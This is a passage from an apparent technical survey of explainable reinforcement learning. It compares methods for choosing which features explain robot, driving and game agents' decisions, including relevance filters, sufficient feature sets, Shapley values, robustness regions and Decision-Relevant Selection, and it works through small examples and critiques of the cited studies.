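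The filter added facts about cooperation as well as shortening the answer, so the gain is not due to brevity alone. To separate the two effects, researchers could test a third version, made of the unfiltered baseline answer plus a sentence listing the robots each task needs. If people did nearly as well with this version as with the filtered answer, most of the benefit would come from the added facts.

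Those facts come from the developer, not from the policy. Suppose a badly trained drone sometimes attempts a rescue alone. The baseline counts the states where this happens as targets, so its answer may reflect the mistake. The filter requires a ground robot to take part, so it moves those states to the non-targets, and the resulting answer describes a drone that waits for help. An engineer looking for this fault would learn more from the unfiltered answer.

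### How a wrong filter hides a dependency

In the search-and-rescue example, the obstacle blocks the way to the fire, but a developer might still decide that only predicates about the fire matter to the question "When does the drone fight the fire?" Suppose the log contains these four situations.

| Drone detects the fire | Team has removed the obstacle | Drone's action |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Move |
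| No | Yes | Move |
| Yes | No | Wait |
| Yes | Yes | Fight the fire |

With both predicates, the answer is "when it detects the fire and the team has removed the obstacle." Without the obstacle predicate, the minimiser cannot distinguish the last two rows, although one is a target and the other is not. The software then answers "when it detects the fire" if it gives priority to targets, which is wrong in the third row, and gives no answer if it gives priority to non-targets.

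A developer can detect this by counting the combinations that appear on both lists before and after filtering. If the count goes up, the filter has removed something that distinguishes the agent's decisions.

The check fails if the log lacks the third situation. For example, a well-trained team might always clear the obstacle before the drone gets near the fire. "When it detects the fire" would then be true of every recorded state, and no combination would appear on both lists. A person who sent the drone out before the ground robots had cleared the way would still be surprised.

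To catch this kind of mistake, the developer can start a simulation with the drone beside the fire and the obstacle still in place. The developer can also run the unfiltered version on a small team, where it takes a fraction of a second, and check each condition that the filter would remove. Some will be coincidences, like the fire in the rescue answer. Changing one condition at a time in the simulator shows which ones affect the drone's decision. The developer has to repeat this work for each new task unless the interface selects features automatically.

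### Questions about the order of tasks

The same team later turned to questions about plans. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let a user ask why the robots don't complete certain tasks in a certain order. The program translates the user's plan into a logical formula. For three tasks it is

P>0 [◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ ◇τ₃))]

Each τ is a task together with the robots that should do it, and ◇ means "eventually". The formula is true if there is any chance that the robots complete the three tasks in that order. A program called a model checker tests the formula by exhaustively searching a map of behaviour made from recorded runs.

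If the plan isn't on the map, the recorded runs may not have covered it. The program therefore restarts the policy from states where the robots have already followed part of the plan, favouring those with few samples. It adds the new runs to the map and checks again. If the plan still fails, the program finds the first task that cannot happen, uses the minimiser to find out why, corrects that part of the plan and continues until the whole plan works.

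In one example, the user wants two robots to remove an obstacle first, then robot I to rescue the victim alone, and then robots II and III to fight the fire. The program replies that the robots must fight the fire before they can remove the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help with the rescue. If a filter had kept only the obstacle predicates, the explanation could not have included the need to fight the fire first.

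The slowest question, about nine agents and five tasks, took 126.8 seconds to answer. In these experiments, the program added only ten runs of up to 50 steps before it rejected a plan. If a behaviour appears in none of ten independent runs from one state, it could still occur in up to 26% of runs from that state. Those runs alone therefore do not justify the conclusion "The robots cannot do this". A better answer would include the number of runs the program tried.

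In a study with 88 people, participants averaged 3.1 correct answers out of 4 with these explanations and 0.6 with a baseline that explained only the first failure in a plan. Two of the four plans in each trial had several failures, and in the example Boggess and colleagues print, nobody could answer correctly without knowing about the second failure. The result shows that people need to hear about every failure, but it probably overstates how much clearer the explanations were in other ways.

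### Teams that act on separate policies

In the work described so far, one joint policy controls the whole team. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, each agent has its own policy, sees only nearby cells and keeps its own record. The agents share no clock, so if robot 1 completes task B and robot 2 completes task C, their records may not show which task was finished first.

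The program combines the records of one run into a diagram. Arrows lead from each task to the next in an agent's record, and tasks that several agents complete together link their records. If no path of arrows connects tasks B and C in either direction, their order is unknown. The program then treats B as a possible condition for C and reports it with "may" instead of "must". For example, an answer might state that the robots must complete task A before C and that they may need to complete B first.

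The word "must" can still overstate the evidence, because the arrows record the order in which an agent did its tasks. A robot that happens to always do A before C produces the same arrow as one that needs to finish A first.

For nine agents and seven search-and-rescue tasks, a "when" answer contained 9 certain and 2 uncertain features, compared with 54 features in a baseline that merged a separate answer for each agent. Both methods took less than a second. However, the developer still has to choose the relevant features by hand, and in the worst case the computation the minimiser needs still grows exponentially with the number of those features.

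The method did much worse in a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks. The agents worked so independently that the answer had 153 uncertain features and no certain ones. In the user study, which covered a much easier case with four agents and four tasks, adding "may" conditions did not slow people down.

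## Selecting the features that explain one decision

A relevance filter requires a developer to know in advance which features matter for each question. For a question about a single decision, such as "Why did you brake?", an interface can instead compute the relevant features from the agent's policy or from a model of its environment. Several methods do this, and they can select different features for the same decision because they measure different things.

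An invented example makes them easier to compare. A self-driving car has three yes/no features:

- a: there is a vehicle in the lane ahead
- b: the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing
- c: the traffic light is red

The car brakes if (a and b) or c. It is approaching a red light behind a slowing van, so features a, b and c are all true, and it brakes.

### Changing one feature at a time

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, worked on an assistant that recommends actions to trainee power-plant operators. They found that an expert's explanations all started from the variable that mattered most in the situation, and they proposed two rules for finding this variable automatically. Both rules change one feature X of the current state s to each of its other values and keep the other features fixed.

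The utility rule looks at V(s), the total future reward expected from following the policy from state s. It scores X by the largest change:

relevance(X) = max |V(s′) − V(s)|

Here s′ stands for each altered state. The policy rule instead counts the altered states in which the best action is different. Under both rules, the explanation includes the feature with the highest score.

With 20 features of ten values each, both rules need only 20 × 9 = 180 look-ups. The policy rule works with any policy that an interface can query, while the utility rule also needs V.

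A companion paper, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues' *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, applies the utility rule first and uses the policy rule to break ties. The plant model has four variables: the pressure in a water drum, two flows, and the power generated. The combined method chose the same variable as the expert in all ten test cases. Picking at random would have matched in two or three, so the agreement isn't luck, but the test was small, with one expert and four variables. A controlled experiment with ten potential users found that explanations helped people learn to run the plant, but the expert had written those explanations by hand, so the experiment didn't test the automatic selection.

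The utility rule can select a feature that has no influence on the action. Suppose the inspection robot earns 10 for an ordinary part and 100 for an expensive one, and inspects both. The price changes V by 90, so the rule may select it as the reason for inspecting an expensive part, although the robot would have inspected an ordinary part too.

The policy rule avoids that mistake but fails on the braking example. The car still brakes for the van if only the light changes to green, and it still brakes for the light if only the van disappears or the gap stops closing. All three features therefore score zero, which leaves the braking unexplained. The interface could also change features in pairs, which would show that the car stops braking if the light is green and the gap isn't closing. Twenty yes/no features have only 190 pairs, but this method would also fail for a decision with three separate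 reasons.

Struckmeier, Racca and Kyrki also wanted to leave irrelevant state dimensions out of explanations in *Autonomous Generation of Robust and Focused Explanations for Robot Policies* (2019). According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they sampled the policy to find the relevant dimensions, which works even if the policy is a black box. In a user study, they measured how well participants felt they understood the agent and took this as a sign of its transparency. This is weak evidence of transparency because an explanation that omits a necessary feature may feel clearer than a complete one. Telling the two apart would require a prediction test.

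### The fewest rewards that justify an action

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain an action by the rewards it leads to. Their explanation lists future situations and how often the agent expects to reach them. It does not identify which features of the current state led to the choice, so it is not a sufficient feature set, despite the similar name.

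The method starts from a full model of the environment. For each situation i that earns a reward, it computes λᵢ, the expected number of times the agent will be in that situation, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying by the rewards and adding up gives the value of the best action:

V = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …

The program sorts these terms by how much each adds above the lowest possible reward. It then includes terms, from the largest down, until the total exceeds the Q-value of every other action. The total counts each omitted term at the lowest possible reward, so the included terms are enough to prove the action is best.

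Suppose the inspection robot earns 10 for each part it inspects and 1 for each step in which the belt keeps moving, and the lowest value of either reward is 0. After its best action, the expected totals are 0.9 parts inspected and two steps of belt movement, so that action's Q-value is 9 + 2 = 11. The inspection term of 9 is enough to explain the choice if the second-best action has a Q-value of 8, but the explanation needs both terms if that Q-value is 10.

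Khan and colleagues tried this on a system that recommends university courses and on one that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. The course explanations needed one of four possible terms in 134 starting states and two in 48. The handwashing explanations needed two to six of 19 terms in 382 states. Explanations needed more terms when the best two actions were close in value. In the course system, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best when one term was enough, and 81% when the explanation needed two.

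Computing the λ values is the slow step, since in general the work grows with the cube of the number of states. To reduce this work, the researchers used decision diagrams that merge states with identical values. Once the policy had been computed, explaining a decision on a laptop of the time took about one second for the course system, which has 117.4 million states. The handwashing system has only 207,360 states but took about four seconds, because its rewards are more complicated.

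Interpreting the proof is harder than computing it. One printed explanation recommends two courses because they are likely to lead to six completed courses "about 0.86 times", which it says is as high as for any other action. The program uses this wording whenever the best action's figure is the highest but less than twice the next one, so the alternative could be at 0.5. A student might wrongly conclude that other choices are just as good. Similarly, a caregiver might read that a situation will occur 12.71 times without realising that this number is discounted.

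Thirty-seven students each rated three of these explanations. The students could understand 59% of the explanations without further information, and 71% gave them extra information that helped them decide. Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of 111 cases and changed their minds in nine of those. The explanations can therefore persuade people, but this doesn't show that they help people spot a bad recommendation. Many students wanted to know why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, and the researchers extended the system to compare the same terms for both.

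### Cutting down a causal chain

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. Each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. Their example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions. A developer draws the arrows, and the system learns the size of each effect from data while the agent trains.

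To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the rewards. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which affects the number of friendly units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. A complete explanation lists the whole chain. A "minimally complete" one keeps only the first variable, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. For the supply depot, the two explanations are the same because the chain has no other variables.

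Leaving out steps can matter in a longer chain. Suppose a robot fetches a key to open a door, enters a store, picks up a part and completes an order. The shortened explanation would mention the key, the part and the order, but not the door or the store. A visitor might not see what the key has to do with the part, although a colleague who knows that the store is locked would follow the explanation easily. The method leaves out the same steps for both because it makes no assumptions about what the person already knows.

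For a "why not" question, the program compares the chain for the actual action with the chain for the action the person asked about, and reports the differences. In one example, someone asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The actual state has one supply depot and the simulated alternative has three. The answer is that building depots is more desirable because it gives the agent more of them, which serves the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The answer doesn't include the number of depots at which the agent would switch to barracks.

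Searching the graph takes little time, but a developer who understands the environment has to draw it, and the explanations will leave out any effect for which the developer forgot to draw an arrow. In a study with 120 people, participants who received causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better and were more satisfied than those in the two baseline conditions, but the effect on trust was not statistically significant.

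A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations*, suggests that a list of features may not be what people look for. It reports that 30 people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations, which mostly referred to a future action that depended on the current one, such as building a barracks in order to train soldiers. The researchers added a prediction of that future action to the causal explanation, and the new explanation outperformed two baselines in a study with 90 participants.

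A causal model can also describe the calculation that produced the policy, so the causes it finds are causes of the agent's choice. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports two user studies in which people strongly preferred its causal explanations to those of other recent systems, though preference alone doesn't measure whether people understood the agent better.

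### Sufficient feature sets

A sufficient feature set is a set of features whose current values determine the agent's action, whatever values the other features have. In the braking example, {c} is sufficient because the car always brakes at a red light. The set {a, b} is also sufficient, because the car always brakes when closing on a vehicle. The set {a} is not sufficient, because the car doesn't brake for a vehicle ahead if the gap is steady and the light is green.

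A simple algorithm finds such a set by deleting features one at a time:

1. Start with all the features.
2. Pick a feature and check whether the others in the set would still fix the action without it.
3. If they would, delete it. If not, keep it permanently.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one check.

One pass through the features is enough. A feature that cannot be deleted now cannot be deleted later either, because letting more features vary only adds states in which the action could differ.

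The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to delete features. If it starts with c, it deletes c, because a and b still guarantee braking. It must then keep both a and b, so the answer is {a, b}. If it starts with a, it deletes a and then b, which leaves {c}. Neither set contains a superfluous feature, but {c} is smaller.

These sets correspond to the prime implicants that the Quine-McCluskey algorithm finds. With the features at their current values, {a, b} is the pattern 11x and {c} is xx1. Each set can therefore be a clause in the answer to "When do you brake?", which keeps the answers to "why" and "when" questions consistent.

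A sufficient set of features guarantees the action but doesn't show that the action depended on it. Someone told only "because the light was red" may conclude that the car would have carried on at a green light, although it would still have braked for the van. An engineer checking the traffic-light detector needs to see both sets, since repairing the detector would not have prevented the braking. An interface can look for a second set by rerunning the algorithm with the features in a different order. Sets also differ between decisions, so a developer who wants to use the same features for all questions has to select them for the whole policy.

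### The cost of checking and of finding the smallest set

The algorithm makes only n checks for n features, but each check can be slow. With 20 yes/no features, a late check might let 19 of them vary, and going through the resulting 524,288 states would take almost nine minutes at a millisecond each.

If the policy is a decision tree, the check is quick. The program tests whether any leaf with a different action is compatible with the values it has kept. For a neural network, the check usually requires a solver that analyzes the network's equations, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

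Sampling is an alternative that takes less computation. The program fixes the chosen features, gives the others random values and checks whether the action changes. If the action never changes in n samples, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on how common exceptions could be, but it can't rule them out.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder than finding a sufficient set with no superfluous features. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that finding the smallest set is easy for a single-layer network, NP-hard for decision trees, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks with several layers. Σ₂ᵖ also contains the problem of shortening a long formula. An interface may therefore be unable to find the shortest reason for a decision quickly, even with a readable surrogate tree.

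A developer could accept a set of features that determines the action in most states instead of all of them. With a alone fixed and the other two features random, the car brakes 75% of the time, so {a} would meet a 70% threshold. This shortens the answer, but Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that even getting close to the smallest such set is hard in the worst case. Deleting features one at a time also loses its guarantee, because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability of the action.

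These results matter less if the answer has to be short. Twenty features have only 1,351 subsets of three or fewer, and a program can check them all, starting with the smallest. If none is sufficient, the interface can report that no reason with three or fewer conditions exists and offer the longer set.

### When some combinations cannot occur

The definition of a sufficient set covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. A gap to the vehicle ahead can't be closing if there is no vehicle ahead, so b is never true when a is false. Among the six possible states, {b} is sufficient on its own, and "because the gap was closing" is a complete reason. But because the definition covers all eight combinations, the algorithm also has to keep a to rule out a state that never happens.

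To get the shorter answer, someone has to tell the program which combinations are impossible. A developer can write a rule, such as "a closing gap implies a vehicle ahead". Using only logged states is less work, but the program then treats rare combinations missing from the log as impossible. If the log contained no green lights, for instance, every set of features would appear to guarantee braking, even the empty set.

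A faulty sensor can also give the policy an impossible combination. If the distance sensor reports a closing gap while the camera detects no vehicle, the car in the example drives on unless the light is red. An engineer testing for sensor faults therefore wants all eight combinations, while the six possible ones are more useful to a passenger.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To use them here, an interface treats the features as the team and calculates how much each one contributes to the agent's action. The calculation needs a function v(S), which gives the probability of the action when the features in S have their current values and the others are random. The Shapley value of feature i is

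φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is equivalent to fixing the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the probability rises when i is fixed.

In the braking example, suppose each unfixed feature is true half of the time, independently of the others. The car then brakes with probability 0.625 when no feature is fixed, 0.75 when only a or only b is, and 1 when c is fixed or when a and b both are. The six orders give these increases:

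| Order | Increase from a | Increase from b | Increase from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| b, a, c | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Average | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.208 |

The averages add up to 0.375, which is 1 − 0.625. The red light gets the largest share because it can guarantee braking by itself. Unlike the policy rule, Shapley values assign credit to all three features, even though no single change would have stopped the car from braking.

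However, Shapley values do not identify a sufficient set of features. The two highest-ranked features here are c and either a or b, and the second is unnecessary. In other cases, the top two are not enough. If the car braked only when all three features were true, each would have a Shapley value of 0.292, and any two of them would not determine the action. An interface that prints the top two features after the word "because" would then give an incomplete reason.

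#### Correlated features

Dependence between features changes their Shapley values even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the six possible states of the braking example are equally likely, and v(S) averages only over the states that match the fixed features. The Shapley values become 0.028 for a and 0.153 each for b and c. Feature a has a value near zero because a closing gap already implies a vehicle ahead.

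Averaging over realistic states can also give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. Suppose the inspection robot ignores its signal lamp, which is on exactly when a part is within reach, and that is half of the time. In realistic states, the robot always inspects when the lamp is on, so the lamp and the part each get 0.25. If the interface instead varies the lamp and the part independently, the lamp gets 0 and the part gets 0.5. Varying them independently shows what the policy responds to, but it relies on states in which the lamp is wrong. A neural network may behave arbitrarily in such states if they never occurred in its training.

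#### Choosing what to explain, and approximating it

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, analysed what v should measure for a reinforcement learning agent. It can be the probability of an action, the reward the agent predicts, or the reward the agent would earn if it could not observe some of the features. For the inspection robot that earns more for expensive parts, the price has a Shapley value of zero for the action, since the robot inspects either way, but a large one for the predicted reward. An interface has to state which of these quantities its Shapley values explain, or a user may mistake a feature that predicts reward for one that drives the choice.

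Calculating exact Shapley values requires v for all 2ⁿ sets of features, which is over a million sets for 20 features, and each v(S) is an average over many states. A program can instead sample random orders of the features. With 2,000 orders and 20 features, it needs about 40,000 evaluations of v. If v is a probability and the program calculates it accurately, the standard error of each Shapley value is at most about 0.02. That would be enough to rank c above a and b in the braking example, but not to separate features whose values differ by 0.01.

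Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train models to estimate Shapley values, so the interface doesn't have to repeat the full calculation for each state. The same training serves many questions, which suits an interface that many people use. But the explanation depends on a second learned model, and a developer has to compare its estimates with exact values on a small version of the problem.

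### Robustness regions and the nearest different decision

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a decision by identifying similar states in which the agent would take the same action and the smallest changes to the state that would make it take a different one. The method works for a deterministic policy with discrete features and only needs to query the policy.

It measures the distance between two states by adding up the differences in the numerical features and adding 1 for each categorical feature that differs. In the taxi problem, moving the taxi one cell and changing the passenger's destination each count as a distance of 1. This avoids PolicyExplainer's problem with the numbering of destinations, but someone still has to decide that moving one cell is as big a change as switching destinations.

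The program searches outwards from the current state. It looks up the agent's action in every state at distance 1, and if the action is the same, it continues to that state's neighbours. The states it can reach without a change of action form the robustness region. The search stops at states where the action changes, and the closest of these are the minimal counterfactual states.

In the braking example, the car still brakes in all three states at distance 1. At distance 2, it brakes if only the light is red, but not if only a or only b is true. The robustness region contains the five braking states, and the two minimal counterfactual states are "a vehicle ahead, a steady gap and a green light" and "no vehicle ahead, a closing gap and a green light". The method therefore finds the double dependence that the policy rule missed. Of the two counterfactual states, the first is useful but the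 second is impossible, because there is no gap to close without a vehicle ahead.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested neural-network taxi agents at three stages of training. They used two states, one where the taxi is next to a waiting passenger and one where it still has to drive to a passenger.

| Situation | Training | Agent's action | States in region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger at the taxi | None | Drive north into a wall | 9 |
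| Passenger at the taxi | Half | Pick up | 3 |
| Passenger at the taxi | Full | Pick up | 3 |
| Passenger elsewhere | Half | Drive north, away from the passenger | 1 |
| Passenger elsewhere | Full | Drive south, towards the passenger | 125 |

The trained agent picks up the passenger only in a precise position, but it drives south from many positions and with many combinations of passenger and destination. A small region can therefore mean either a precise rule or an erratic one, so its size is useful as a score only if someone knows which to expect. In a second test, an agent crossed a small empty grid, and its decision to move forward had a region of 16 states in one place and two in another. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the smaller region as a sign of brittleness, but a change of action after a small change of position can also be correct.

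One unusual state can change which features are needed to explain the pick-up decision. The decision's region contains three states that differ only in the destination, and Elashkin and Grumberg call the destination irrelevant to the pick-up. But the taxi problem has four destinations, so the agent must do something else for the fourth. That destination is presumably where the passenger is already standing, which happens only after a completed trip. Under the strict definition, the sufficient set for this decision must therefore include all four features: the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. If the interface excludes that state, the set no longer needs the destination.

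Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that their regions include states the agent may never reach. They count this as an advantage for probing a policy, which is reasonable for an engineer. But for someone who wants to know what could realistically have changed the decision, the interface should filter out unreachable counterfactual states or at least mark them. In the taxi problem, only 404 of the 500 states are reachable, and a program can list them all. In larger problems, it may be hard to determine whether a state is reachable.

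The full search is exact, so it avoids the fidelity problems of a surrogate model, but it takes longer as the region grows. Irrelevant features enlarge the region. If an agent has 30 yes/no features and 25 of them have no influence on a decision, the region contains at least 2²⁵ states, or about 34 million. At a millisecond per look-up, the search would take more than nine hours.

A shorter version of the search stops once it has checked every state at the distance where the action first changes. It still finds all the minimal counterfactual states, but only part of the region. With 30 yes/no features, checking the 4,526 states within distance 3 takes under five seconds, while checking the 53 million within distance 10 takes almost 15 hours. The search therefore takes longer when more features must change to alter the decision. An interface can set a limit and report, for example, that no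 change to three or fewer features would have altered the decision.

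## Selecting one set of features for a whole policy

If an interface selects features separately for each decision, the vocabulary of its answers keeps changing. A developer can instead choose one set of predicates for all the answers. The set must be small but still distinguish the states in which the agent acts differently.

### When different decisions look the same

If the inspection robot inspects a part at 20 centimetres but waits at 60, and no predicate in the set distinguishes the two distances, any formula over these predicates gets one of the two states wrong.

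*Intention-aware policy graphs* measures the problem with the action entropy of an abstract state:

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

Here P(a) is the share of the time that the agent takes action a in that abstract state. The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it splits its time evenly between two actions. A robot that waits 97% of the time and inspects 3% has an entropy of 0.19. A program scores a set of predicates by averaging the entropies, weighting each abstract state by how often the agent is in it.

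Selecting the predicate with the lowest average entropy can pick the wrong one. The paper gives the example of an agent at a traffic light that can go up, down, left or right. The light is yellow about 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. Going up earns a reward on green and a penalty on red, and no other choice earns either. Suppose the agent always goes up on green, picks one of the other three actions at random on red, and picks any of the four at random on yellow. If a developer can keep only one predicate, the average entropy is 1.84 with "the light is green" and 1.80 with "the light is red". The method therefore selects "red", which merges the rare green light with yellow. An interface could then report only that the agent goes up 32% of the time when the light isn't red, although going up on green is the one thing it does reliably and for a reward.

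Comparing rewards takes into account how much the choice of action matters in each state. A program builds a surrogate that uses only the predicates and copies the agent's action frequencies, then compares its average reward with the agent's. A large drop means that the predicates omit something important. A gap near zero is less informative, because the surrogate may earn a similar reward by behaving differently. In some of the paper's experiments, the surrogate earned a higher average reward than the agent.

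### Splitting states along important features

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that finds important features while it divides the states into groups. Its output is an Abstract Policy Graph, a diagram in which each node is a group of states where the agent takes the same action. The arrows show how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. The program needs a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the value V of each state, and a record of transitions, which can come from training. It works as follows:

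1. Discard every recorded transition in which the current policy would have acted differently.
2. Group the remaining states by action.
3. Calculate the importance of each yes/no feature within each group.
4. Find the highest importance in any group, and split that group into the states where the feature is true and those where it is false.
5. Recalculate the importances for the two new groups and repeat step 4 until none exceeds a threshold t.

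The importance of a feature is

I = |q₁ − q₀| × √(p₁p₀)

where q₁ and q₀ are the average values of the states in the group with the feature true and false, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the group that those states make up. A feature that is the same throughout a group has an importance of zero.

Topin and Veloso set t to the smallest difference in Q-value between the best and second-best actions, which was 1 in their tests. They interpret the importance as the expected change in value if the feature switches. But the square root is never more than one half, so the formula gives at most half the difference between the two averages. If a feature is true in half of the group, the averages can differ by 2t before the program splits the group, and if it is true in only 1%, they can differ by about 10t. A rare circumstance can therefore stay hidden inside a larger group, which is a problem for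 an engineer looking for an unusual fault.

The number of elementary steps grows at most with the square of the number of features and in proportion to the number of transitions. For 20 features and 50,000 transitions, that is about 20 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Topin and Veloso tested the program on PrereqWorld, an artificial production task in which making one item may use up others. Each feature records whether the agent has a particular item, so 15 items give 32,768 states. When the program received transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, it classified features as important or unimportant correctly over 93% of the time. With 80%, its accuracy rose to 98.7%. Topin and Veloso attribute the remaining errors to the order of the splits, since the program always makes the most important split available and never revises it.

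The graphs also stayed small. As the number of possible states rose from 32 to about a billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. But in this test the program received half as many transitions as there were non-terminal states, or about 270 million for the largest task. The result shows that the policy has a short description, but a developer with an ordinary log may find it harder to obtain. PrereqWorld also supplies exactly the features that matter to its rules, so the tests provide little evidence about what happens when the features are badly chosen.

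### What the splits leave out

The splits don't always include the features needed for a "when" answer. For example, in the inspection robot's four-row log, each state leads to the next: the feed is off, the feed is on, a part is detected, a part is within reach. With 10 points for inspecting, a loss of 1 for each step of waiting and a discount factor of 0.9, the values of the four states are 4.58, 6.2, 8 and 10.

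The program first groups the states by action, which separates the one inspecting state from the three waiting states. Among the waiting states, the feed has an importance of 1.19, detection has 1.23, and "within reach" has 0 because it is false in all three. With t at 1, the program splits on detection and stops. "Within reach" is the only predicate that distinguishes the last waiting state from the inspecting state, but the program never splits on it because grouping by action has already separated those two states. Keeping only the features used for splits would therefore remove "within reach", the feature that the answer depends on most.

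The program can split on a feature that has no effect on the action, just as Elizalde and colleagues' utility rule can select such a feature when explaining a single decision. If ordinary parts are worth 10 and expensive ones 100, price has an importance of up to 45 within the inspecting group, although "When do you inspect?" can be answered without it. A developer who wants predicates for "when" answers has to compare the groups with each other as well as look within them.

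### Decision-Relevant Selection

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, compare every pair of states, whether or not the agent takes the same action in both. They start from a list of K candidate predicates, which they call concepts, and choose at most k of them. They measure how different two states are by their Q-distance:

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

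The maximum is over all actions a. The abstraction error of a set of predicates is the largest Q-distance between any two states in which every predicate in the set has the same value. If this error is zero, merging those states loses no information that affects the expected reward.

Their example is a ring of four states, numbered 1 to 4, in which the agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3 and nothing in state 2 or 4. Raman and colleagues don't give the discount factor, but 0.9 reproduces their results and gives these Q-values:

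| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

Only one of two candidate features can be selected: "the number is even" or "the number is a multiple of 3". Selecting "even" merges state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The rows within each pair are identical, so the abstraction error is 0. Selecting "multiple of 3" merges states 1, 2 and 4 and leaves state 3 separate. The entries for staying differ by 1.9 between states 1 and 2, so the abstraction error is 1.9.

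A policy that uses only the feature "even" can stay in the odd states and move in the even ones, which earns an average of 9.5 over the four starting states. A policy that uses only "multiple of 3" has to take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. The best such policy keeps moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, and it earns an average of 9.1 because it leaves state 1 even though staying there would earn more.

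#### The optimisation

The Decision-Relevant Selection algorithm writes the choice as an optimisation problem. Let xⱼ be 1 if the program selects predicate j and 0 otherwise. Let Y(s, s′) be 1 if the program counts states s and s′ as separated. The program then minimises

Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′))

which is the total Q-distance between states that remain merged. The choice has to meet three conditions:

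- Σ xⱼ ≤ k, so the program selects at most k predicates.
- Y(s, s′) can be 1 only if at least one selected predicate has different values in s and s′.
- Among the pairs of states in which the agent takes different actions, the program separates at least a share ρ.

In the ring, "even" leaves a total distance of 0. "Multiple of 3" leaves the pairs 1–2, 1–4 and 2–4 merged, with a total of 3.8. If the agent moves right from both 2 and 4, "even" separates all four pairs of states whose actions differ, while "multiple of 3" separates only two. With ρ at 0.75, the program would reject "multiple of 3" whatever its total.

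Raman and colleagues prove that choosing the best set is NP-hard, but in their experiments selection took less than ten minutes in every task, and calculating the Q-values took less than another ten. The program merges states that have the same value for every candidate feature, so the size of the problem depends on how many different combinations of values the log contains. In the video game Pong, with 228 candidates, 200,000 steps produced only 1,951 combinations.

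They also prove that the algorithm finds the smallest possible abstraction error for k predicates, but only if ρ is 0 and the program cannot count a pair as separated while a pair with a larger Q-distance remains merged. In the experiments, they dropped the second condition, which had reduced performance in CartPole, and set ρ to 0.75, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested. That version minimises the total distance, so it may leave one very different pair merged to separate many pairs that differ slightly.

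#### How much the loss bound guarantees

If e is the abstraction error, a policy that sees only the selected predicates loses at most

2e / (1 − γ)²

of expected total reward compared with the best policy, from any starting state. Raman and colleagues take this bound from earlier work on merging states. With e at 0, it guarantees that nothing is lost. Otherwise it is usually far too loose to help. In the ring, "multiple of 3" has a bound of 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, but no policy can earn more than 10, and the largest actual loss is 0.9.

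The bound gets looser as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, it is 20,000e. If the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when e is below 0.005. Errors in the Q-values loosen it further. If each estimate can be wrong by up to δ, the abstraction error can rise by as much as 4δ, which adds 80,000δ to the bound. The abstraction error can still help to rank sets of predicates, but each set's performance has to be measured by experiment.

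#### Results with a quarter of the predicates

In each of five tasks, Raman and colleagues kept a quarter of the candidate predicates and trained a new policy on them. The tasks included MiniGrid, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and Glucose, where it chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient. They compared their algorithm with random selection, a method that picks the predicates whose values vary most, and a greedy method that picks those that best account for differences in Q-values. When the policies received the true values of the predicates, the algorithm's score was higher than the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 28% in MiniGrid, 44% in Glucose and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong.

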